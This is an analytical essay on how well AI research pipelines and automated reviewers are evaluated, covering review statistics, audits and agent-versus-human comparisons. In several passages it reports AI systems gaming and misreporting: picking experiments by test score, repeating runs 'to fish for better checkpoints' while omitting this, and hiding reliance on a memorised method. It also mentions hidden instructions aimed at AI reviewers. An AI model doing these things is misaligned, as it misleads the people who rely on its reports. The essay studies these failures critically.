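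Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and asked it to choose the best. They then swapped the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were therefore using test scores to decide what to report.

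Finally, they asked an AI auditor to detect the four flaws in sets of projects, half of which had the flaw in question. It was right 51.4% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when also given the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of 53.7% and 81.5% from a later version of the study.

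The comparison probably understates how much a paper can reveal. Luo and colleagues had to insert many of the flaws by hand, and for data leakage they did so by editing the code and logs, which may have left no trace in the paper. The auditor still raised false alarms for 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a flaw, fewer than a quarter of the projects it flagged would have one. Artefacts make it possible to find these flaws, but someone still has to check the auditor's reports.

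### An invented case: only one possible answer

Suppose a health service starts to publish a yearly league table of waiting times at its 500 clinics. A pipeline asks whether a bad position pushes a clinic to do better. It takes each clinic's rank in the first two tables, from 1 for the shortest wait to 500 for the longest, and defines

improvement = first rank − second rank

The pipeline finds a correlation of 0.5 between initial rank and improvement, so the clinics that started lowest tended to climb the most. The same pattern appears in every region. The paper concludes that public rankings help the worst clinics improve.

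Every number matches the logs, the code does exactly what the paper describes, and anyone who reruns it gets the same result. A novelty check finds no earlier study of these clinics. Yet the result follows from the definitions. Let r be the correlation between the two years' ranks. Both years use the same ranks from 1 to 500, so they have the same variance V. The covariance of first rank and improvement is V(1 − r), and the variance of improvement is 2V(1 − r). Therefore

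correlation = V(1 − r) ÷ √(V × 2V(1 − r)) = √((1 − r) ÷ 2)

This correlation is positive unless every clinic keeps the same place, because a clinic at the bottom can only move up and one at the top can only move down. With r = 0.5, the formula gives 0.5, which is what the pipeline found. If the second year's ranks were completely random, r would be about 0 and the correlation would be about 0.71, which would look like even stronger evidence for league tables.

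An audit for mismatches would not find this fault, because the parts of the study are consistent with each other. A better test is to ask, before running the study, what result would count against the claim, and here no result would. Comparing the changes in waiting times with those at similar clinics outside the league table would fix the design, because the result could then count against the claim. Fujimura's check for results that follow from definitions is meant to catch this fault before a study begins.

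### How much consistency a contribution needs

To count as a contribution, a paper needs to be consistent on the points its main claim depends on. If the 84% in the first example belongs to the baseline, the new method has no demonstrated advantage. If the paper only gets the length of training slightly wrong, the advantage may be real and a correction is enough. Requiring perfect consistency would be too strict for human research as well. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of about 250,000 p-values in psychology that found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. Errors in a paper's account of the work also matter less when readers can verify the result directly, as they can with a proof.

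Even when a system's methods are very consistent, most of the scientific work remains. GPT-6 Astra passed at least 90% of the integrity checks in 13 of its 15 submissions, but it met at least 90% of the scientists' conditions for success in only four. The scientists had also given it a direction worth pursuing, which a pipeline that chooses its own question does not start with.

A study is consistent when its parts fit together. A pipeline could correct any mismatches in the clinic paper without showing whether the result is new or important.

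## Acceptance by human and automated reviewers

Few readers have time to check a paper against its code and logs, so most rely on peer review. Developers of research pipelines often present acceptance by a conference or journal as evidence that their systems do real research. The strength of that evidence depends on how many papers they submitted and how much the reviewers could see.

### The workshop test

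In 2025, the developers of The AI Scientist submitted three of its papers to the ICLR workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave the paper on compositional regularisation scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers scored too low for acceptance. Lu and colleagues had decided in advance to withdraw all three, but the organisers told them that the compositional regularisation paper would very probably have been accepted.

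The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of n papers has an independent chance p of acceptance, then

chance that at least one passes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If three papers each have a 70% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Almost any three typical submissions would therefore have produced at least one acceptance, and on average they would have produced about two. Even if each paper had only a 20% chance, at least one would be accepted 49% of the time. A pipeline that wrote 100 papers with a 5% chance each would almost certainly get at least one accepted. An acceptance means little unless the reader also knows how many papers the developers submitted. Lu and colleagues report this number, along with the selection they made before submitting.

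The reviews also show that a paper can get good scores from reviewers who miss its details. The reviewer who gave a 7 described the method as a penalty on changes in the network's hidden state, its running memory of the sequence. The penalty applied to the embeddings, but the paper had not made this clear. One of the reviewers who gave a 6 reported a confidence of only 2, a level meant for reviewers who may well have misunderstood the core of a paper. Neither reviewer mentioned the overlap between training and test questions.

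Zochi, a system from the company Intology, met a higher standard in 2025, when ACL, the leading conference in computational linguistics, accepted one of its papers for the main conference. But people took a larger part in Zochi's work. Lu and colleagues describe a collaboration in which people steered the experiments and made the figures by hand. They add that nobody outside the company can tell how often people intervened in other ways, because the system isn't public. The acceptance is good evidence that people and software together produced a publishable paper, but not of how much each contributed.

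### What reviewers check and how often they agree

On the NeurIPS review form, reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution separately, give an overall score, and rate their own confidence. They also list strengths, weaknesses and questions for the authors. They typically assess only the finished paper, not the intermediate stages of the study. Reviewers are unpaid, and in 2021 just over 8,000 of them handled 9,122 submissions.

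That year the conference's organisers measured how much a decision depends on who happens to review the paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how they duplicated a random 10% of submissions and sent the copies to two separate committees. Neither committee knew about the duplication. For the 882 papers still in the running when the first reviews came out, the decisions were as follows:

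| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected, or authors withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected, or authors withdrew | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If each had accepted papers at random at the same 22.7% rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). They agreed more often than chance would predict, but each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. In an earlier experiment at the same conference, in 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or about 26%.

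Higher standards made selection more arbitrary. The two committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special attention, and only three papers were on both lists. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

ICLR has not run such an experiment, but it publishes its reviews. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses them to simulate pairs of committees. With three reviewers on each committee, the simulated disagreement for 2021 matches the 23% at NeurIPS.

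Acceptance is evidence of a paper's quality, but limited evidence. A paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. Part of the reason may be that merit is hard to define. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that when co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

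### Automated reviewers and past decisions

An automated reviewer is cheap enough to score every paper a pipeline produces. To validate one, developers usually give it papers that a conference has already judged and count how often it reaches the same decision. Lu and colleagues tested The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer on ICLR papers in this way. Since far more papers are rejected than accepted, they used a measure that gives both groups equal weight:

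balanced accuracy = (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects) ÷ 2

The Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of the 2025 papers that ICLR had accepted and rejected 48% of those that ICLR had rejected. Its underlying model could not have seen these papers in training. For a human comparison, Lu and colleagues treated one NeurIPS committee's decisions as correct and tested the other committee against them. The second committee accepted 48% of the papers the first had accepted and rejected 83% of those the first had rejected. Balanced accuracy was about 66% in both cases, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people.

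People and the Automated Reviewer make opposite kinds of error, which the average does not show. People reject many papers that another committee would accept, while the Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that a conference rejected. For judging a pipeline, wrongly accepting papers is much worse than wrongly rejecting them. Suppose that only 5 of a pipeline's 100 papers deserve acceptance. At these error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 4 of those 5, but also about 49 of the other 95, so only 8% of the papers it accepted would deserve it. With a human committee, the figure would still be only about 13%.

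This calculation assumes that the error rates are the same for AI-written papers, but the validation included only papers by people. In a human paper, clear writing and sensible experiments often go together because the same person was careful about both. A language model can write clearly about an experiment that went wrong. An automated reviewer that treats clear writing as a sign of sensible experiments may therefore do worse on AI papers than on the papers used to test it.

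The pass rate also depends heavily on the instructions. In a smaller comparison, the Automated Reviewer wrongly accepted 45% of rejected papers with its normal prompt. This rose to 88% when Lu and colleagues told it to accept if unsure, and fell to 18% when they told it to reject if unsure, though it then missed more of the good papers. With the standard conference prompt, it rejected all three workshop papers. With a prompt adapted to workshops, it accepted one, the paper the human reviewers had favoured.

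### ResearchArena with and without the artefacts

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared reviewers' conclusions from a manuscript alone with their conclusions when they also had the artefacts. Their setup, ResearchArena, gives an ordinary coding agent a computer science topic and short guidelines for each stage of a study. Three agents each worked on 13 topics three times, producing 117 papers at about $9 per paper.

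The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public automated reviewer, scored the manuscripts on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. It also scored 200 human papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, and the human papers averaged 5.42 when weighted by the conference's acceptance rate. On this evidence, the agent's papers matched a typical human submission.

But the Stanford reviewer barely distinguished accepted human papers from rejected ones. It gave accepted papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for the conference's own reviewers. If its scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time, so matching the human average on this scale is weak evidence of quality.

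Zhang and colleagues also read the text of each automated review and judged whether it amounted to a recommendation to accept. By this measure, the Stanford reviewer accepted 76% of the papers ICLR had accepted and 52% of those ICLR had rejected, or about 60% of a typical mix of submissions. It accepted only 41% of Claude Code's papers, so its written comments were less favourable to the agent than its scores.

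The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs, and two of the researchers audited each paper by hand:

| Agent (39 papers each) | Score from the manuscript | Score with the artefacts | Paper contradicts the artefacts | Fabricated or faulty references | Too little experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
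| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (Kimi K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. Claude Code scored clearly higher than Codex when the reviewer saw only the manuscript, but the two scored almost the same when it also saw the artefacts. Claude Code's papers were longer and had more figures and tables, while Codex ran modest studies and usually reported them accurately. When Codex repeated eight of the topics on much faster hardware, its average score with the artefacts fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26.

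The reviewers and their instructions changed too, so the drop in scores may not be due only to what the artefacts revealed. No one inspected the code behind the 200 human papers, and some of those would probably have lost points as well. The audit is stronger evidence because checking a reported number against the results file depends less on judgement. The agents ran on models from early 2026, and newer models may report their work more accurately.

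### FARS and its human reviewers

FARS provides the largest set of human reviews of papers from one pipeline. The company Analemma gave the system nine starting topics and let it choose its own questions. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that the system wrote 166 papers in 417 hours during its first public run, at about $1,120 each. Analemma released all of them, including the weak ones.

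Analemma chose 88 volunteers from 583 applicants, and 55 of them wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers. These reviewers had access to the code, logs and raw results, and had to check the papers' claims against them. They were not to mark a paper down for its length, which suited the system's short papers, and they were to count a well-tested negative result as a full contribution.

The average paper scored 3.23 on a scale where 6 is the threshold for acceptance and 10 is the maximum. No reviewer gave any paper an 8 or a 10. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers, only two received a 6 from all of them. About 18% of all reviews gave a 6, so if reviewers had given out the same scores at random, roughly two of the 95 papers would have received only 6s. The corpus may contain a few good papers, but the reviews do not reliably identify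 them.

The papers scored highest on presentation, averaging 2.46 out of 4, compared with 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. But presentation correlated least with the overall rating, at 0.45, compared with 0.65 for soundness and 0.74 for contribution. Reviewers criticised the experiments in 93% of reviews, including all those that gave a 6. The best papers stood out more for novelty, which reviewers praised in 54% of the reviews that gave a 6 but in only 22% of those that gave a 0 or a 2.

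Reviewers formally reported integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers. Such reports appeared in 44% of the reviews that gave a 0 and 2% of those that gave a 6. This may mean that honest papers were better, or that reviewers marked a paper down after finding a false claim.

The volunteers were not an independent committee, since Analemma recruited them, they chose which papers to review, and two of the named reviewers also co-wrote the report on FARS. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, which might have made some of them harsher. In about three quarters of the reviews, they disclosed using a language model, mostly to summarise the paper or polish their wording.

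The Stanford automated reviewer gave the FARS papers an average score of 5.00, nearly two points higher than human reviewers did. It gave weak papers higher scores than people did, but rated only 1.8% of all the papers at 6 or above, compared with 11.4% for the human reviewers. Tang and colleagues sensibly treat its scores as a rough way to compare systems, not as a prediction of acceptance.

### Do AI reviewers agree about AI scientists?

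In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 75 papers from five pipelines, scoring each paper from 1 to 5. To produce the papers, they took 15 research proposals that FARS had written and gave the proposals, or the matching datasets, to four other systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist. They then added FARS's own papers.

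FARS received the highest average score from each of the three reviewers, between 2.14 and 2.47. Gemini's and Claude's rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. GPT-5.4's rankings agreed much less with the other two, at about 0.32. Ravideshik and Kejriwal take the agreement between Gemini and Claude as validation of automated review.

The published scores do not support this. Claude gave all 60 papers from the other four systems the lowest possible score, and Gemini did the same for 59 of them. The high correlation therefore comes almost entirely from the gap between FARS and the other systems. Among the 15 FARS papers, the rank correlation between Gemini and Claude is only about 0.17. The two models could tell a fairly complete paper from a very poor one, but they hardly agreed on which of the complete papers were better.

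The study also had no human ratings for comparison, so even perfect agreement among the models could have meant that they made the same mistakes. The setup favoured FARS, because the other systems ran on GPT-4o, a much older model, and a language model had merged up to three separate studies into each of The AI Scientist's papers.

### Revising a paper until it scores well

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It applies directly to a pipeline that revises its papers to please an automated reviewer. As a simple model, let a paper's score be the sum of its scientific worth W and everything else that affects the reviewer, P, such as confident wording or a familiar structure. Suppose a pipeline produces several versions and keeps the one with the highest score. If W and P vary independently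 and follow bell curves, then on average

gain in worth = gain in score × σ(W)² ÷ (σ(W)² + σ(P)²)

σ(W) and σ(P) are the standard deviations of worth and of everything else across the versions. In an invented example with 20 versions, σ(W) is 0.3 points and σ(P) is 0.6. The best version will score about 1.25 points above the average, but only 0.25 points of that is extra worth. If the versions report the same experiment and differ only in wording, σ(W) is close to zero and almost the whole gain is presentation. A clearer paper is still more useful, but its finding is no more important.

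CycleResearcher, one of the systems in Ravideshik and Kejriwal's comparison, was trained together with a reviewer model that criticises its drafts. Ravideshik and Kejriwal cite an average score of 5.36 for its papers, compared with 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for accepted conference papers. When Tang and colleagues gave six of its papers to the Stanford reviewer, which had no part in the training, the average was 2.78. This gap may be an example of Goodhart's law, but six papers are very few and the two scales may not match.

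In November 2026, Liu and colleagues published a mathematical model of how the same problem could spread through a whole field. Authors choose between exploratory research and research designed mainly to be accepted. Reviewers choose between checking a paper carefully and judging it by quick signals of quality. Both groups drift towards whatever pays better. If x is the share of authors who aim mainly for acceptance and y is the share of reviews that rely on quick signals, then in the main example

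advantage to authors of aiming for acceptance = −0.1 + 0.4y

advantage to reviewers of quick review = −0.2 + 0.4x

Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of papers designed for acceptance, while quick reviewers accept 45% and 65%. Papers designed for acceptance also take less work to write, so authors start to prefer them once more than a quarter of reviews are quick. These papers add to reviewers' workload, and once more than half of authors write them, quick review becomes the better choice for reviewers too. Each group's choice then reinforces the other's. Depending on where it starts, the field settles on either exploratory work with careful review or papers designed for acceptance with quick review.

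The acceptance rate is 65% in both outcomes, so counting publications would not reveal any change. But if a paper designed for acceptance is worth 60% as much to science as an exploratory one, the value of the accepted work falls by 40%. The damage is also hard to reverse. In this example, either independent careful reviews of more than 75% of submissions or a large enough reward for careful reviewing would restore the better outcome. The reward can be temporary if it lasts until enough people have changed their habits.

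Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. If they instead assume that papers designed for acceptance are worth more than exploratory ones, the same shift benefits science. The model shows how a field could lose value without researchers noticing, but not that this has happened in any field.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records. It found good evidence that AI is increasing both the production of papers and the automation of reviewing, and that authors can raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the science. Some public manuscripts have contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, and fabricated papers have passed AI review in experiments. There is much less evidence on how authors respond to countermeasures, or on whether today's papers and reviews distort later research.

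Wang and colleagues also point out that a test on past papers can overstate an AI reviewer's reliability, because those papers were not written for that reviewer. This limitation applies to the Automated Reviewer's validation against ICLR decisions, where it reached a balanced accuracy of 66% on papers whose authors could not ask it for a score and try again.

### Is it unfair to ask for more than review?

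Lu and colleagues call submission to blind peer review "perhaps the ultimate and fairest test" of an AI system's research. There is a good case for this view. Universities and funders treat peer-reviewed publications as evidence of a person's ability, and asking more of a machine looks like a double standard. Blind review also protects AI papers from prejudice. Reviewers' errors don't obviously favour machines, since a careless reviewer can reject a good AI paper as easily as accept a bad one.

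A paper that passes blind review has met the venue's standard, whether a person or an automated pipeline wrote it. But acceptance at a workshop that admits 70% of submissions does not prove that a person has made a frontier contribution, so it does not prove that a pipeline has either. Even at a leading conference, reviewers judge a paper before other researchers have had a chance to build on it, so they can only predict its importance.

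Reviewers of human work also rely on trust that is not yet justified for pipelines. They rarely check whether an experiment took place, because they assume that the author ran it and would face serious consequences for inventing it. Tang and colleagues told their reviewers to drop this assumption, and the integrity problems they found suggest this was right. A person who submits an AI-generated paper can take responsibility for its claims, but that protects readers only if the person has checked them.

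A pipeline that can write 166 papers in 417 hours has many more chances at acceptance than most people do. An equal standard would therefore require a pipeline's developers to say how many papers they produced and submitted, as Lu and colleagues did. It would also let reviewers inspect the code and logs behind human papers, since people also make mistakes and occasionally cheat. Until someone inspects the code and logs for a matched set of human and AI papers, it will remain unclear how much of the gap that ResearchArena found is specific to AI.

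## Agents' research compared with human research

A review score shows whether a paper meets a venue's standard, but not how well its author would do against other people on the same problem. Three studies from August to November 2026 compared agents with people more directly. One gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, another asked models to match a recent invention, and the third compared hundreds of agents' studies with human papers. In all three, the agents contributed less that was new than people did, but weaknesses in each comparison limit what it can show.

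### Two questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the main research question of a paper that is not yet public, does its own study and writes it up. The original authors then grade the result as they would a conference submission. Because the paper is not public, the agent cannot look up the answer or remember it from training, and the judges know the question far better than a typical reviewer.

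They took their questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was whether researchers can split a language model's persona, its stable pattern of behaviour, into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The second was how to build a detector for neural networks that make predictions from tables, such as medical or financial records. The detector had to use a property specific to these networks and raise an alarm when a network had become less accurate on new data, before anyone knew the right answers.

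Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had $3,000 in model credits, further credits for computing, and access to the open web, and could send drafts to several AI reviewers. People intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The original authors gave the papers these marks:

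| Criterion | Persona paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The persona paper got its best mark for originality. Its reviewer, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, thought the method and results seemed new, although they built mainly on earlier work. Africa also noted one surprising finding. Earlier research had shown that training a model on harmful answers to a narrow set of questions can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not.

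The tests were much weaker. The agent picked five traits by hand, including cheerfulness and verbosity, and trained models on text typical of each. It measured each trait mainly by the share of the model's output words that were on a list for that trait. Africa called this measure potentially circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will tend to use cheerful words whatever else has changed. When the agent gave a rival method the same training budget, its own method no longer outperformed the rival.

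The agent working on the detector tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and argued that no detector of the required kind could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, agreed from experience that the signals it had tried don't work, but called the general conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent then offered a detector that uses only a network's predictions, which Nguyen recognised as either an existing method or part of one. The detector beat two established ones on artificial data, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its AUROC on real data was 0.60. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a harmful change higher than a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

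### Good hypotheses, weak tests

Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents also did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented machines that kept crashing. From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

1. Poor judgement of what a publishable paper needs. The agents drew conclusions from small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated artificially.
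2. Uncreative responses to problems. When reviewers criticised an experiment, the agents added caveats or narrowed the claim instead of designing a better experiment.
3. Little backtracking. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never started again from a different approach.
4. Poor awareness of resources. Both agents spent less than half of their credits for the model, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.
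5. Drift from the instructions. The agents ignored rules about how long to explore, and both papers ran onto a tenth page when NeurIPS allows nine, which would have led to rejection without review.

The persona agent, for example, planned 42 hours of exploration with three methods. After five hours, it saw some positive results from the first method and never tried the other two.

The agents began with their most ambitious hypotheses and dropped each one after a small test, so they were likely to lose their best ideas first. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect. For example, if an agent has three true hypotheses and gives each one quick test with a power of 30%, it will wrongly drop the most ambitious one 70% of the time and all three 34% of the time (0.7³). A more powerful first test could save this agent's best hypothesis, whereas extra ideas would only give it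 less ambitious ones to fall back on.

The agents also received plenty of criticism. Over fifteen rounds of review, the AI reviewer built into the scaffold never recommended acceptance. In its last review of the detector paper, it raised the same objection as Nguyen, that six failed signals do not prove that no signal can work. But it listed serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. Kirgis and colleagues caution that, because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

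The co-authors disagree about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their first conclusions. At least early in the runs, the logs fit poor judgement better than a shortage of ideas, since the agents had good hypotheses and discarded them on weak evidence. Later, they needed new ideas and failed to find them. Africa observed that the persona agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting with each one it dropped.

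### Two cases and judges with a stake in the question

Before the main runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that the original authors would rate an agent's paper a weak accept or better, and the median estimate was 30%. At that rate, two papers would both fail 49% of the time (0.7²), so two failures alone are weak evidence. The very low marks and the similar complaints in both reviews are stronger evidence.

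The judges knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Africa commented that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a remark Africa would have left out of a real review. A judge who already has an answer may find it hard to value a different one. However, other experts could check many of the criticisms, such as the claim that the detector repeats published work. Nguyen also praised the honest account of limitations in the detector paper, so the reviews were not simply hostile.

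No human researchers worked on the same questions under the same six-day limit. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing. Their projects had also succeeded well enough to become conference submissions, while the main experiment counted every agent run, including the bad ones. But the agents were given a good question and didn't have to find one themselves. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because neither agent used all the time it had.

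### Matching an invention the models had not seen

The research group Epoch AI replaced the judges with a measured target. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from its test, InnovationEval, in which a model must invent a technique for post-training, the training a language model receives after it has learned to continue text. The standard is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

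Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had met SDPO in training, each had 3,000 hours of computing on a GPU, a chip for training neural networks. They had no internet access and had to improve on a strong baseline. Their results can be expressed as a share of what SDPO achieved:

share of the gain = (new method's score − baseline's score) ÷ (SDPO's score − baseline's score)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO 60, for instance, a method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

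On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training considerably slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of the method that met the task's rules, the share fell to 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from earlier techniques the model had copied. Claude Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

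The models' own reports made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score more likely by chance. Their working records show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report omitted them. Both reports also described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Someone who read only these reports could easily have mistaken an old or useless method for an invention.

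Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable behaviour. Their agents started with bold claims and withdrew them when the results were poor. Subagents, to which the main agent delegates work, misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. The task may explain the difference, because the models in InnovationEval had a number to beat. The main runs of the two studies also used different models.

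While Epoch AI was finishing its study, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score in the test by partly reconstructing SDPO. It searched the supplied code for the name "SDPO", but its report did not mention SDPO or say that the method built on existing work. Owen and Bye attribute most of the score to memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments, and its main claimed novelty was a change that contributed little.

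A high score alone is therefore poor evidence of invention if the answer may have been in the training data. The low scores are also hard to attribute solely to a lack of ideas. None of the models matched SDPO, even when they remembered it or when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper, so they evidently had trouble making a known idea work.

InnovationEval also compares the models with a single human success, the training method SDPO, and leaves out the many methods researchers try that fail or help only a little. Most human teams might also have failed to match SDPO with 3,000 GPU-hours, but nobody tested this. Jaffe and Sherburn did give people and models the same computing limit, and found that Claude Opus 5.5 was better than the experts at choosing experiments for set problems. InnovationEval's single target can't show how often a model would invent something useful, but it does show that these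 models were far from matching SDPO.

### A society of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues from November 2026, compares far more studies. Maier (2026) gives a detailed account in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and discussed it in chat rooms they had set up themselves. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People chose the topics, hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code, fix errors or edit papers.

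Most of the studies trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. A shared record linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Once the agents gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, they cited both equally often. Of the studies, 22.6% reported support for their main hypothesis.

Ahmad and colleagues matched 202 of these studies with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models read the full texts without the authors' names and scored them on a ten-point scale. Maier reports these average differences:

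| Criterion | Agents' score minus human score |
|---|---|
| Claims that fit the evidence | +2.08 |
| Rigour of the experiments | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to repeat the study | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The first laboratory's result is good evidence that one way of organising agents can produce papers that look rigorous.

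The judges saw only text, and other results from the same project give reason to doubt such judges. Ahmad and colleagues tested 21 versions of text-only AI judges, and every one failed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled. In a journal that the agents founded, referees who read only the text objected to a real flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. They raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so an objection barely helped to tell a faulty paper from a corrected one.

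Checks that ran the code were much more informative. One agent turned 276 criticisms by referees into scripts and ran them on the stored data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. These figures come only from papers that had been criticised, and there are no equivalent figures for human research. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with a high score for claims that fit the evidence. When agents recalculated main findings from the stored files, they reproduced every one they tested. The problems were in the conclusions the papers drew from numbers that were mostly sound.

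A common mistake was treating a failure to find an effect as proof that none exists. Maier reports that 68% of 552 abstracts with null results made this mistake. The agent that declared the detector impossible made much the same mistake on a larger scale. Elsewhere in the society, agents mistook thousands of errors from an overloaded service for a scientific finding and plotted them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

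The small gap in novelty is also uncertain, and the real gap may be larger. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, AI judges rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. If the Gemini models share that bias, they overrated the novelty of the agents' papers.

### Accepted papers against unfiltered ones

Ahmad and colleagues found a much larger difference when they looked at a single subject. Continual learning is the problem of teaching a neural network new things without making it forget old ones, and more of the agents' studies concerned it than any other subject. The researchers compared 125 of these studies with 166 papers that major conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026:

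| | Agents' studies | Accepted human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduces a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposes a solution that beats the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves and offered no solution. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use.

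The comparison favours the human papers because conferences had already rejected many others, while nobody had filtered the agents' studies. About 25 of the 125 agents' studies introduced something new. A conference that accepted 32% of submissions, as ICLR did in 2025, would take 40 of the 125. Even if it picked all 25 of the new ones, they would make up only 63% of the accepted papers. For that share to reach 90%, the conference would have to accept about 22% or fewer and make almost no mistakes. Real committees are much less accurate, so filtering probably explains only part of the gap.

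Incentives may explain some of the remaining difference. Conferences favour papers that introduce something, so people have reason to present their work as a new method. The agents could earn equal credit for a negative result, and a replication can be valuable without introducing anything. A low rate of new methods might therefore partly reflect the agents' weaker incentive to attempt them. A comparison would be fairer if it included all the projects that human laboratories began in the same period, even those they abandoned, or if blinded specialists first selected the best of the agents' studies.

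The agents also built on each other's work less than their number might suggest. Maier reports that citation chains among the studies were no longer than expected by chance. In controlled trials, showing agents one another's scores made them converge on an early high-scoring approach instead of exploring different ones.

### Better scaffolds and newer models

Cong Lu, who helped to create The AI Scientist, thinks the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had too few guardrails, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story. The article says Lu also thinks a stricter scaffold could easily solve some of their problems. Before the runs, the twelve collaborators were asked whether a stronger scaffold could fix the deficiency if an agent failed to produce even a moderately good answer. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

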